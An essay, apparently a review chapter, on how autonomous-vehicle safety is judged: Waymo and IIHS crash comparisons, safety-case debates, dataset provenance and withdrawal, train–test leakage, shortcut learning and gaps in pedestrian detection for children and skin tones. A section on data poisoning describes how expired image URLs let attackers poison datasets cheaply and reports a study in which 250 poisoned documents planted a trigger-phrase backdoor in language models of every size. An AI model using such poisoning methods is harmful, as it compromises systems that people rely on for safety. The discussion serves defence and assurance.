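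Waymo's own researchers produced the latest peer-reviewed comparison. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, examined 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the study in 2026, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). The crash data come from reports that companies must by law file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

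The human benchmark uses 2023 crash and mileage records from the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Scanlon and colleagues combined these with detailed traffic counts to compare Waymo with people driving in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same hours. Matching the hours matters because taxis operate late at night, and between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends human drivers crash 2.7 to 6.2 times as often per mile as they do on average.

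| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's rate compared with the benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

A 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, allowing for chance. None of these ranges comes near zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. For injuries of any kind, Waymo reports 359 fewer crashes than the benchmark predicts. Together with the 82% reduction, that implies about 80 crashes where human drivers would have had about 440.

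Adjusting for place and time makes Waymo look better, but it accounts for only part of Waymo's advantage. People driving on the same streets and at the same times as the fleet would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average local driver, depending on the crash outcome. Even if the highest factor applied to injury crashes, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 69% below the unadjusted average.

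*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that has been submitted to a journal, provides a check from outside Waymo. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of all 736 incidents and kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

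The choice of benchmark greatly affects the figures. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and raises it to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police records for the urban area, and also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 90% lower than that of human drivers by its own method and about 76% lower by theirs, so the direction of the result is secure, but its exact size is uncertain.

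The average human driver has an old car, which is another possible objection to comparing human drivers with Waymo. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insuring autonomous fleets, the study found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest generation of cars.

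There is less data on crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, who are among the people a perception system most needs to detect. In the IIHS data, Waymo had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The ratio for cyclists is 1.19, but its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the fleet could be much better or much worse than human drivers. Waymo's page, which covers over five times as many miles, lists 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65 expected. Deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison.

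The test is hard to apply to companies other than Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file reports, which cannot show how often any of them crash.

Tesla publishes collision rates for its supervised system. On its exemption page, it claims 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. These results are for the car with an attentive human supervising, so they don't measure how the software would perform alone. Tesla acknowledges that its separate comparison with the average American driver depends on assumptions about reporting, but considers the improvement "clear and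 undeniable". Electrek objects that Tesla counts crashes differently from the government data it uses for comparison.

Even a flawless crash record is evidence about the whole car rather than any one component. Waymo combines cameras, lidar, radar, detailed maps and a separate check on each planned path, so a car may avoid a pedestrian whom the camera network missed but lidar detected. Another manufacturer could not conclude from Waymo's record that a camera dataset of similar make-up would be good enough for its own cars.

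### What safety engineers object to

Engineers who want a written safety argument before the car drives object to both rival views. With the data flywheel, developers learn from a failure after a car has encountered it, and measuring a crash rate requires crashes. Somebody may be hurt in the process, and pedestrians never agreed to take part.

Waymo replies that it does not wait for problems to appear on the road. Its simulator lets other traffic react to the car's moves, so the company can discover and test some very rare events before a real car encounters them. Many of the real collisions it learns from are also minor. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles by less than 1 mph. This figure excludes collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo also argues that delay causes harm, citing a study by the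 RAND Corporation, a research institute, that compared releasing a system only slightly better than human drivers with holding out for a much better one. In the model, early release prevented more harm.

This is a serious answer for a system already known to be somewhat safer than people, as RAND assumed, but it does not help a company decide whether its first driverless car is that safe. Waymo's position is also a little awkward, because it relies on simulation to find dangers in advance yet insists that no amount of simulation reproduces what a car meets when it drives alone. If both claims are true, some failures will first appear in traffic with nobody at the wheel.

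The triggers are also a weak point, because they catch only the kinds of events they were designed to detect. Suppose a network has learned to treat wheelchair users as background. If it does so with high confidence, a trigger based on uncertainty does not fire. If the car also happens to pass at a safe distance, it does not brake hard and no passenger complains. The fleet could repeat the mistake thousands of times without adding a single scene to the training set.

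The usual remedy is to have several triggers that fail in different ways. Lidar, for example, would probably still register the wheelchair. Waymo uses a separate Critic because it says the software would otherwise risk "grading its own homework". But the Critic, the simulator and the driving software all derive from the same underlying model, so they may miss some of the same problems. A team could estimate what its triggers miss by labelling a random sample of the driving they did not flag. Neither of Waymo's two accounts reports such an estimate.

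Crash statistics describe past driving, but a new software version may behave differently, and a new city may have trams, snow or unfamiliar road signs. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo does not yet operate. Waymo's main figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities they cover has much snow. The figures also pool all software versions, because dividing the miles into smaller groups would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. In Atlanta, the newest of the five areas, the cars have had no crash with a serious injury in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance.

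Waymo, the leading example of success on the road, agrees with the safety engineers that new versions and places should be reviewed before release. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) sets out twelve acceptance criteria, which the company applies to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. Waymo states that its crash statistics do not establish that the system is "safe enough". It makes that judgement in its safety case and uses the statistics to check it afterwards.

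Waymo's record offers some reassurance that its cars remain safe as the software changes and the service enters new cities. An earlier study found 80% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers over 7.1 million miles, and Waymo's page reports 82% fewer over 271.3 million. More than half of those 271.3 million miles were driven after September 2025. The benchmarks differ somewhat, but a sharp decline in safety in newer versions or cities should have lowered the figure. Teoh and colleagues also conclude that the company has maintained its level of safety while expanding. It is therefore reasonable to expect Waymo's next release to be safe too, although one bad release could do harm long before it showed up in a pooled average.

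Teoh and colleagues caution that human crash rates include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat the average without being "safe". It could still miss people whom an attentive driver would see.

### Five questions of fact

Much of this dispute is about values, such as how much risk the public should bear while a company learns. But the three views also make different predictions about data, and evidence can bear on those. They part on five questions:

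1. Does the source of the data affect the safety of the finished system? Advocates of specification expect an unreliable source to leave faults that later checks can miss. Supporters of scale expect the flywheel to remove them, and those who judge by results expect any that matter to show up in the crash record.
2. Do developers overlook dangerous faults when they do not understand what their data contains? If triggers and road results reveal such faults anyway, studying the dataset closely is mostly wasted effort.
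3. How much do labelling errors harm a detector, and can a larger quantity of data make up for them? The economic case for cheap labels depends on the answer.
4. Can a dataset cover rare situations well enough? One side would list them and collect examples, another would let a fleet find them, and the third would infer from a low crash rate that the car can handle them.
5. Does written documentation let an outsider check the choices behind a dataset? An assurance case needs it to. A company that asks the public to judge its cars by their crashes has much less use for it.

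## Whether the source of the data can be trusted

The same images and labels will produce equally good detectors whether the supplier is honest or dishonest. A team that can open every file might therefore ask why the source matters.

The source of the data has to be trustworthy partly because nobody opens every file. At five seconds per image, a reviewer would need about 174 eight-hour days to look through a million images. Some facts also can't be checked from the image, such as whether the lidar was properly aligned or whether the people pictured agreed to appear.

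*From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reviews research on machines with built-in AI, such as vehicles and industrial equipment. It separates source quality (the data's origin, the state of the sensors and how people handled the data) from content quality (whether the values, labels and coverage suit the task). It defines data as trustworthy to the extent that "verifiable evidence justifies relying on" it for a specified task at a given time. Provenance, one part of that evidence, can establish the data's origin and history but does not prove that the recorded values are correct.

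### A source that does not suit the task

Data from an honest and well-documented source can still be unsuitable for the intended use. Person re-identification is the task of recognising the same person in images from different cameras. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) tested CLIP-ReID, a network trained on MSMT17, a dataset of 4,101 people recorded by 15 cameras. It measured mean average precision, which is higher when the network ranks other images of the same person above images of different people. CLIP-ReID scored 66.2% on MSMT17, but 50.6% on images from a university campus (the Market-1501 dataset), 38.6% on images from an underground station and 7.9% on photographs of celebrities.

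Some of these test sets are harder, such as the station images, which are dark and blurry. Difficulty does not explain the result on Market-1501, where OSNet, a much smaller network, scored 83.6%.

For this kind of risk, provenance is mainly useful as an early warning that takes little effort to obtain, because a good test would reveal most of the same problems. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, knowing that the images came from Germany was enough reason to look for signs that do not apply on British roads. A team still has to test the detector on images from its own operational design domain to find out how much a mismatch matters.

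### An unknown chain of handling

OSNet's score is suspicious for another reason. Balasubramanian gives MSMT17 as the training set for both networks, yet OSNet scored only 3.4% on MSMT17. A network should not score 25 times higher on a dataset it was not trained on than on its training set. Most likely, OSNet's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, came from training on Market-1501. If so, its 83.6% score does not measure how well it works with unfamiliar cameras.

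A small overlap between training and test data can be hard to notice. A car maker might download a pretrained pedestrian detector and test it on a public dataset without knowing that the detector's developers had trained it on some of the same images. The score would be a little too high, but neither the weights nor the images would look wrong, so the car maker could find the overlap only from a record of the training data.

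Driving data often passes through several groups before it is used. *Driving on Memory* (2026), a study of whether driving benchmarks measure what they should, uses the NAVSIM benchmark. NAVSIM's data comes from OpenScene, which builds on an earlier dataset, nuPlan. The study also starts from weights that another group had trained for NAVSIM. At each handover, someone could drop frames, convert coordinates or correct labels, and the last user would see only the result. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes a dataset that researchers used for years before anyone discovered that several versions existed, with different measurements for some of the same observations.

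A fault early in the chain can also corrupt the baseline that engineers later use to detect faults. Gopinath and colleagues describe a simulation of aircraft hydraulics in which readings from a slowly drifting sensor entered the training data. The model's recall fell from 91.1% to 78.3%, and removing the influence of the bad readings reversed much of the loss. The reviewers infer from this and from work on poisoning that a monitor that compares new data with a faulty baseline may miss the original fault or detect only a symptom. They present this as a pattern across studies, which no single study has tested from start to finish.

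In a perception system, the same thing could happen if a supplier's lidar was slightly misaligned and the annotators placed every box to match its readings. If the training and test images both came from that supplier, they would contain the same error and the test score would stay high. The supplier's calibration record might reveal the fault, if the supplier had measured the alignment. A few scenes recorded with the team's own sensors would be a better check, because they would not require trusting the supplier. Annotation companies' mistakes also enter the data, as label errors.

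### Data that its creators have withdrawn

In 2014, researchers at Duke University set up eight cameras on campus and recorded students walking to and from classes. The resulting dataset, DukeMTMC, contains more than 14 hours of video of about 2,000 students, according to the investigation *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset*. DukeMTMC became a standard resource for tracking pedestrians from one camera to another.

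One of the dataset's creators admitted to breaking two of the university ethics board's conditions by recording outdoors and releasing the data without protections. The admission appeared in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper The Duke Chronicle. The team had put up posters with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and nobody had asked. But *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) recounts that the students had not consented and that researchers in the United States, Europe and China could obtain the footage. The creators took the dataset down in 2019 after critical research and a report in the *Financial Times*.

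Other researchers had already built datasets from the footage. One of them, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of cropped images of individual pedestrians and stayed online. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 papers published after the withdrawal that used the data, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. Their larger study, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), examined a fifth of the papers that cite DukeMTMC or its derivatives and counted 73 uses in 2020 alone. These are minimum figures, because nobody has a systematic way of finding every derivative. DukeMTMC's web page had stopped working and the apology never appeared in an official channel, so a newcomer could easily miss the withdrawal.

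Researchers who know that the Duke data was withdrawn sometimes use it anyway. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) mentions that the creators abandoned the Duke datasets over privacy, but three of its six test sets come from them. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) also notes the retraction, but still compares methods on DukeMTMC because it was one of the two datasets that the reviewed studies used most. This suggests why researchers keep using the dataset, since without it they can no longer compare a new method with the old ones. In January 2026, Balasubramanian included DukeMTMC-ReID among nine test sets and described its cameras and lighting without mentioning the withdrawal.

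The same happened with MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs that Microsoft also withdrew in 2019. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of methods for disguising faces, uses a dataset derived from it and acknowledges that the people shown did not consent.

Filming students without their consent harms the students, but the footage is still an accurate record of pedestrians, and a detector can learn from it as well as from any other. The consequences for road safety are indirect. No one is responsible for correcting errors in a withdrawn dataset, and an outside reviewer may have no legitimate way to obtain it and repeat a test. If a company has to delete the images, it must retrain its detector and repeat the safety tests.

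Inspection is also a poor way to find unlawful material in a very large collection. LAION-5B, a set of 5 billion captioned images from the web, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that companies had made substantial use of LAION-5B for commercial models, although its creators advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation.

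Restrictions on the use of data may also not be passed on to those who use the code or models built on it. NAVSIM's code and the weights that *Driving on Memory* starts from both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but the underlying nuPlan data is for non-commercial use only. A car maker that read only the licence on the weights would not learn of the restriction. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which was licensed for non-commercial research, and only three passed on that condition. The makers of two leading AI toolkits could not give an official answer on whether a licence on data also binds a model trained on it.

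Driving data is especially awkward in this respect because most of it comes from companies, each with its own terms of use (*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System*, 2025). Video datasets in general often lack records. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), an audit of published datasets, found neither a licence nor a statement of intended use for 36% of the video datasets.

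A public register of withdrawn datasets would help. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that whoever withdraws a test dataset should publish a report with the key details and notify the dataset's users. If the creators have lost interest, government agencies or industry groups could keep lists of withdrawn datasets instead. A team could check its records against such a list only if it knows which older datasets its data came from.

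### Whether scale dilutes tampering

Accidental faults are often visible to someone who looks for them, but in data poisoning a person chooses the changes and can try to hide them. One form of poisoning creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a poisoned detector might overlook pedestrians only when a certain pattern is in view, so its test score would be normal unless the test images contained that pattern. A data flywheel or a crash record would give no warning either until the pattern appeared on a real road.

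In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance on such threats. They warn that many large image collections are only lists of web addresses. When an address's registration lapses, a stranger can buy it and replace the picture, and anyone who later downloads the collection gets the replacement. The agencies estimate that buying enough addresses to poison a collection can cost as little as $60.

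Supporters of large datasets might reply that a few bad examples will have little effect among millions of good ones. The guidance does recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, as long as these are few.

Five months later, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so dilution should have protected them.

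The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The same pattern appeared when finished models were trained further. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. In one experiment, further training on clean text alone slowly weakened a backdoor. Clean data may therefore help if it comes after the poisoned data, but mixing in more of it from the start is a weak defence.

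The figure of 250 comes from text models, so it cannot be taken as a threshold for pedestrian detectors. A language model is usually trained on most of its text once, whereas a detector is trained on the same labelled images many times, so the number for detectors could be higher or lower. The backdoors were also simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they would survive the safety training that commercial language models receive. Still, the result means that a perception team cannot assume its detector is safe from a bad source just because that source supplied a tiny share of the images.

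Scale also makes tampering harder to find. If k of N images are poisoned and a reviewer checks n images at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned image is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If a dataset of 100,000 images contains 250 poisoned ones, a reviewer who checks 1,000 images at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. With the same number of poisoned images, the chance falls to 22% in a dataset of a million and to 2.5% in one of ten million. The chance of detecting the poisoning is lower still if the reviewer cannot always recognise a poisoned image on sight. Unlike checking more images, knowing where each image came from lets the team concentrate on the sources that a stranger could have altered.

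### What the controls can establish

Suppose a team orders 200,000 labelled night images from an outside supplier. It can start by writing its criteria for the supplier into the contract: where and with which sensors to record, how to document calibration, and when to report that someone has withdrawn permission. The agencies that issued the 2025 guidance suggest that buyers also consider requiring formal certification that the data is free of known compromised material. This certification covers only known problems, so an honest supplier can certify a dataset without knowing that somebody else has poisoned it. An audit tells the buyer more because it shows how the supplier works, but only for the sites and records that the auditor examines.

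After delivery, the team needs a version history, which lists the changes between releases of the dataset, and a lineage record, which traces each image from the camera through every processing step to the models trained on it. If the supplier later reports a faulty camera, the team can use the lineage record to find all the affected images and every detector trained on them. The NSA guidance recommends storing each permanently resized or cropped image as a new entry in a ledger where entries can be added but not changed without detection. The ledger will also preserve any errors in the supplier's original information, such as the wrong location for a recording.

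Cryptographic hashes let a team check that image files have not changed since the supplier hashed them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. The supplier computes a code for each image before sending it, and the team computes it again on arrival and checks that the two match. The supplier can also digitally sign the list of codes, so the team can confirm who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. These checks are very reliable, but they do not show whether the supplier drew each bounding box in the right place. They also cannot help with data gathered from the web, where there is no agreed original to hash. The agencies advise organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it for now.

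The remaining control is to check the content of the data. The team collects a small reference set with its own sensors, labels it carefully and compares the supplier's data with it. It can also relabel a random sample of the delivery by the same procedure. If it relabels 300 images and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the images have errors. That is good evidence against a widespread fault, but 1% of a delivery of 200,000 images is still 2,000 images, many more than the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed to poison a language model.

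The table shows how three of these controls would cope with four imagined faults in the delivery.

| Fault | Hashes and signatures | Lineage record | Trusted reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a few files after delivery. | Reveal the change | Helps to establish when it happened | Would probably miss it |
| The supplier's lidar was out of line. | Miss it | Identifies the affected images once someone suspects the sensor | Can reveal it, if the team used its own sensor |
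| The supplier included images from a withdrawn dataset. | Miss it | Reveals it, if the record is honest and the team checks for withdrawals | Misses it |
| An employee of the supplier plants a few altered images before signing. | Miss it | Narrows the search afterwards | Would probably miss it |

No control covers every row of the table, and none of the three would reliably catch the dishonest employee. For that, the team depends on how the supplier vets its staff and restricts access, which the team can address through criteria and audits. A reviewer could examine the written justification that Schnitzer and colleagues ask for much more closely if it listed which of these checks the team made and what each one could not rule out, instead of merely stating that the supplier is reputable.

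### How much research connects source and safety

Gopinath and colleagues searched for studies from January 2020 to February 2026 on data quality and trust in AI-driven embedded systems. They started with 693 records, read 32 papers in full and kept 27. They identified 16 concerns in these papers, five about source quality and eleven about content quality. Of the 27 studies, 16 cover source quality, 24 cover content quality, and many cover both.

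Eleven studies monitor a system while it runs, for example by rejecting an input that looks unlike the training data, but only three try to protect training data or model updates from corruption. The count of three is low partly because the reviewers excluded security studies that had no evidence on data quality, so it does not cover all research on poisoning. One author screened and coded the studies alone, and a second person might have decided some borderline cases differently.

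The studies contain evidence that bad data weakens models. In one experiment, as researchers added noise, prediction error rose and a trust score based on measures of data quality fell, with a correlation of −0.95 between the two. This supports checking the content of data, but such a score would not necessarily fall if a supplier's data looked clean but contained a backdoor.

No study in the review covers the full lifecycle, from the first requirements through collection and training to operation and retraining. A full-lifecycle study could compare detectors built from well-documented and poorly documented sources and count the dangerous failures of each. Without one, safety engineers cannot say how often a bad source leads to a missed pedestrian, although they can explain how it could.

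## What developers miss when they do not understand their data

A team can know where its data came from, confirm that nobody tampered with it and find no fault in the labels, but still build a detector that performs worse in use than in tests. Such a team lacks data understanding, which means knowing what the dataset contains, how its makers produced it, what it leaves out and what its labels mean. Ordinary tests often miss the problem because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images.

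### The same streets in training and testing

Video makes it easy to leak training data into the test set. Suppose a team labels ten frames a second, as in the driving dataset Argoverse 2, and puts a random 70% of the frames in the training set. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only 14 centimetres between frames. The chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.3² = 91%, so the test would mostly measure how well the detector has memorised the people in its training data.

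Argoverse 2 and nuScenes avoided this by keeping each driving sequence whole when dividing the data. This is fair for testing object detection, because the same vehicle should not appear in the same position in both sets. But the recording cars kept returning to the same streets, and nuScenes covers only about five square kilometres of Boston and Singapore.

Researchers later used both datasets for online mapping, the task of drawing the lanes, road edges and pedestrian crossings around a car from its sensors, without a stored map. Because streets do not move between visits, a network that recognises a building can reproduce the map it saw in training instead of working out the road layout. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), the study by Lilja and colleagues that Abbaspour and colleagues cite, measures the overlap and its effect on several mapping methods. The scores below are mean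 average precision, out of 100, for the MapTRv2 method.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation samples within 5 metres of a training sample | 79.4% | 45.0% |
| Test samples within 5 metres of a training sample | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| Score with the original division | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Score with separate areas of the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Average score with separate cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

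The ranking of the methods hardly changed, so it was still a fairly reliable guide to which was best, but the score of 72.7 would have badly misled an engineer who relied on it to decide whether a car could drive on unfamiliar streets.

Adding data inflated the score further. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points with the original split between training and test data, but by no more than 0.7 points when the two came from separate areas. The extra frames had mainly helped the network memorise the streets. One network drew a side road that was not visible in any of the camera images, which also suggested memorisation.

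Pedestrians move, so these figures do not carry over to pedestrian detection. A detector could still memorise that a particular post on a particular corner is not a person, and then give false alarms at similar posts elsewhere. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend separating training and test data by place and time, and searching for near-duplicates with image-similarity hashing, which gives similar codes to similar images. Hashing would catch neighbouring frames but could miss the same street filmed from the opposite lane, so the team also needs location records.

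### Cues that work only in the collected data

A network can also learn a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the collected data but not after deployment. Some of the clearest early cases come from medical imaging, because researchers in that field often pool images from different hospitals.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Their networks often did worse on X-rays from a hospital system that had not supplied training data. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from.

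A network can score higher by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from if one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another. For example, if hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, with pneumonia in 300 of A's and 10 of B's, a network that flags every image from hospital A finds 300 of the 310 cases, a recall of 97%, without detecting anything in the lungs. It also raises 700 false alarms, so it is clearly a poor model. But a network that combines the hospital cue with some real signs of disease will score higher than it would using those signs alone, and the cue is useless at a third hospital.

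Two years later, many developers of COVID-19 detectors took their positive and negative images from separate collections, so an image's source almost perfectly predicted its label. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, reports that most of the papers it discusses took comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five in Guangzhou, while the COVID-19 patients were not children. A network could score well by telling adults from children. The exposure settings offered a further cue, because hospitals usually give children less radiation (*Explainable Machine Learning for COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification With Texture-Based Features Extraction*).

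In 2021, Roberts and colleagues systematically reviewed AI models for COVID-19 chest imaging. According to *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, none was robust and reproducible enough for routine clinical use, partly because of biased datasets and insufficient validation. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* tested models built in the same way and attributes most of their performance to shortcuts. Better data collection reduced the opportunity for shortcuts but did not eliminate it.

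The problem has continued since the pandemic. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested newer models that connect images with text, and all of them did worse on X-rays without a chest drain. Doctors insert this tube after they have found something wrong, so a model that relies on seeing it will do worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Perception systems for driving can also learn shortcuts. Some pedestrian detectors combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which such detectors generalised poorly because an imbalance in the dataset had made them depend on thermal features. Such a detector might miss a pedestrian who is clearly visible in the ordinary image but barely warmer than the wall behind them.

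The team retraining SMIRK's detector for real streets could unintentionally create a shortcut. Suppose it takes most of its pedestrian images from a public dataset and, to reduce false alarms, adds images of empty roads from its own test car.

| Source | Images with a pedestrian | Images without |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| The team's own camera | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The source alone predicts whether an image contains a pedestrian 90% of the time, even though the totals look balanced, with 10,000 images from each source and 10,000 with a pedestrian. The detector may learn to associate the colours and lens of the team's own camera with an empty road, and in the car every image will come from that camera. A detector that relied on this shortcut would still score well on a test set drawn at random from the same 20,000 images.

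### Which pedestrians a detector misses

An average score can also hide a gap between groups of people, and the best evidence of this concerns children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K, a driving dataset from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Two annotators labelled pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The final 2025 version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports that the detectors missed an average of 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults.

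Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children. The margin of error on a miss rate m, measured on n people, is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

With 591 children and a miss rate of 44%, the margin of error is 4 percentage points either way, far less than the gap of 20. The night-time part of EuroCity Persons has only 68 labelled children, so its margin is about 12 points. A team with so few children in its test set could easily overlook a moderate gap.

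A better detector does not necessarily close the gap in miss rates between children and adults. In the 2023 figures, Faster R-CNN, one of the strongest of the eight detectors, missed 28% of children and 7% of adults.

Li and colleagues think size is the likely cause, because both children and undetected pedestrians tend to have small boxes. They did not compare children with adults whose boxes were equally tall, which would have separated the effect of size from that of having few children in the training data. Developers need to know which is responsible, because they would fix a shortage of examples by adding images of children but might need a better camera if the problem is too few pixels.

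The tests may also leave out the hardest cases. Li and colleagues labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible. *Descriptor* calculates that a child one metre tall, 50 metres away, is 16.5 pixels high in one of its infrared cameras and 23.3 in the other. The child would reach 50 pixels only at about 17 or 23 metres from the car, but a car travelling at 100 km/h has to detect a pedestrian at least 50 metres ahead to brake in time. Ordinary cameras usually have a higher resolution, so with them the cut-off excludes children only at greater distances.

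The evidence on skin tone is conflicting. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, sorted people in BDD100K into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups and found that average precision was 4 to 10 points lower for the darker-skinned group. Neither the time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the difference. But their validation set had only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, and they calculated that they would need about 12,000 and 4,000, respectively, to confirm a gap of 5 points. The gap also appeared in the larger training set and across many models and settings, which supports their finding.

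Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that eight detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often than lighter-skinned ones, by 7.5 percentage points on average. Almost all of that difference came from two detectors, with gaps of 31 and 28 points, while the other six averaged about 0.2 points. In the final version of the paper, the average over all eight was 0.44 points. The earlier figure still appears on a King's College London news page, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, which attributes the differences to training data with more light-skinned people.

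Newer detectors complicate that explanation. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) tested the detector DETR on FACET, a set of general photographs with skin-tone labels. DETR did better on people with darker skin by every measure except its confidence scores. Its training images contain 262,465 people, but nobody knows the exact mix, so the result is hard to trace back to the data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that another detector, YOLO11, found men slightly more reliably than women in one photo collection and women more reliably than men in FACET. It concludes that YOLO11 does not introduce significant bias, though neither collection was made for driving.

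In photographs, skin tone varies together with lighting, distance and clothing. Pathiraja and colleagues therefore also used a driving simulator, where they could change the pedestrian while keeping the street and fog the same. They found that the effect of skin tone depended on the mix of people in the scene. Together, these studies give a developer good reason to test for a skin-tone gap but no dependable estimate of its size.

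Groups that developers do not think to protect can matter as much as the familiar ones. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons. On average, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. People seen from the side are often crossing in front of the car. A hidden lower-body joint raised the miss rate by 21.1 points, compared with 4.7 for a hidden part of the head. The gaps for pose and viewing angle remained when the researchers excluded small figures.

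Counting alone is not enough to judge a dataset, because a group that is common in it can still be hard to detect. People with straight arms were three times as common in these images as people with a bent elbow, but the detectors missed the people with straight arms 4.9 percentage points more often. However, the detectors were trained on other datasets, where the proportions may differ.

### How to inspect a dataset

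Most driving datasets are too large for anyone to examine every image. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) advises asking who made a dataset, in what setting and with which equipment, because those choices limit what it can represent. For the team retraining SMIRK's detector, the easiest place to start is the collection protocol. The team would need only an hour of reading to learn that EuroCity Persons counts wheelchair users as riders, and that its camera sat behind the windshield, perhaps at a different height from the team's own.

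The team should then view a random sample of images with the bounding boxes drawn on, and note what tends to appear alongside pedestrians. Like a random search for poisoned images, this seldom finds rare faults, but it works well for finding common patterns in the dataset, such as children always holding an adult's hand.

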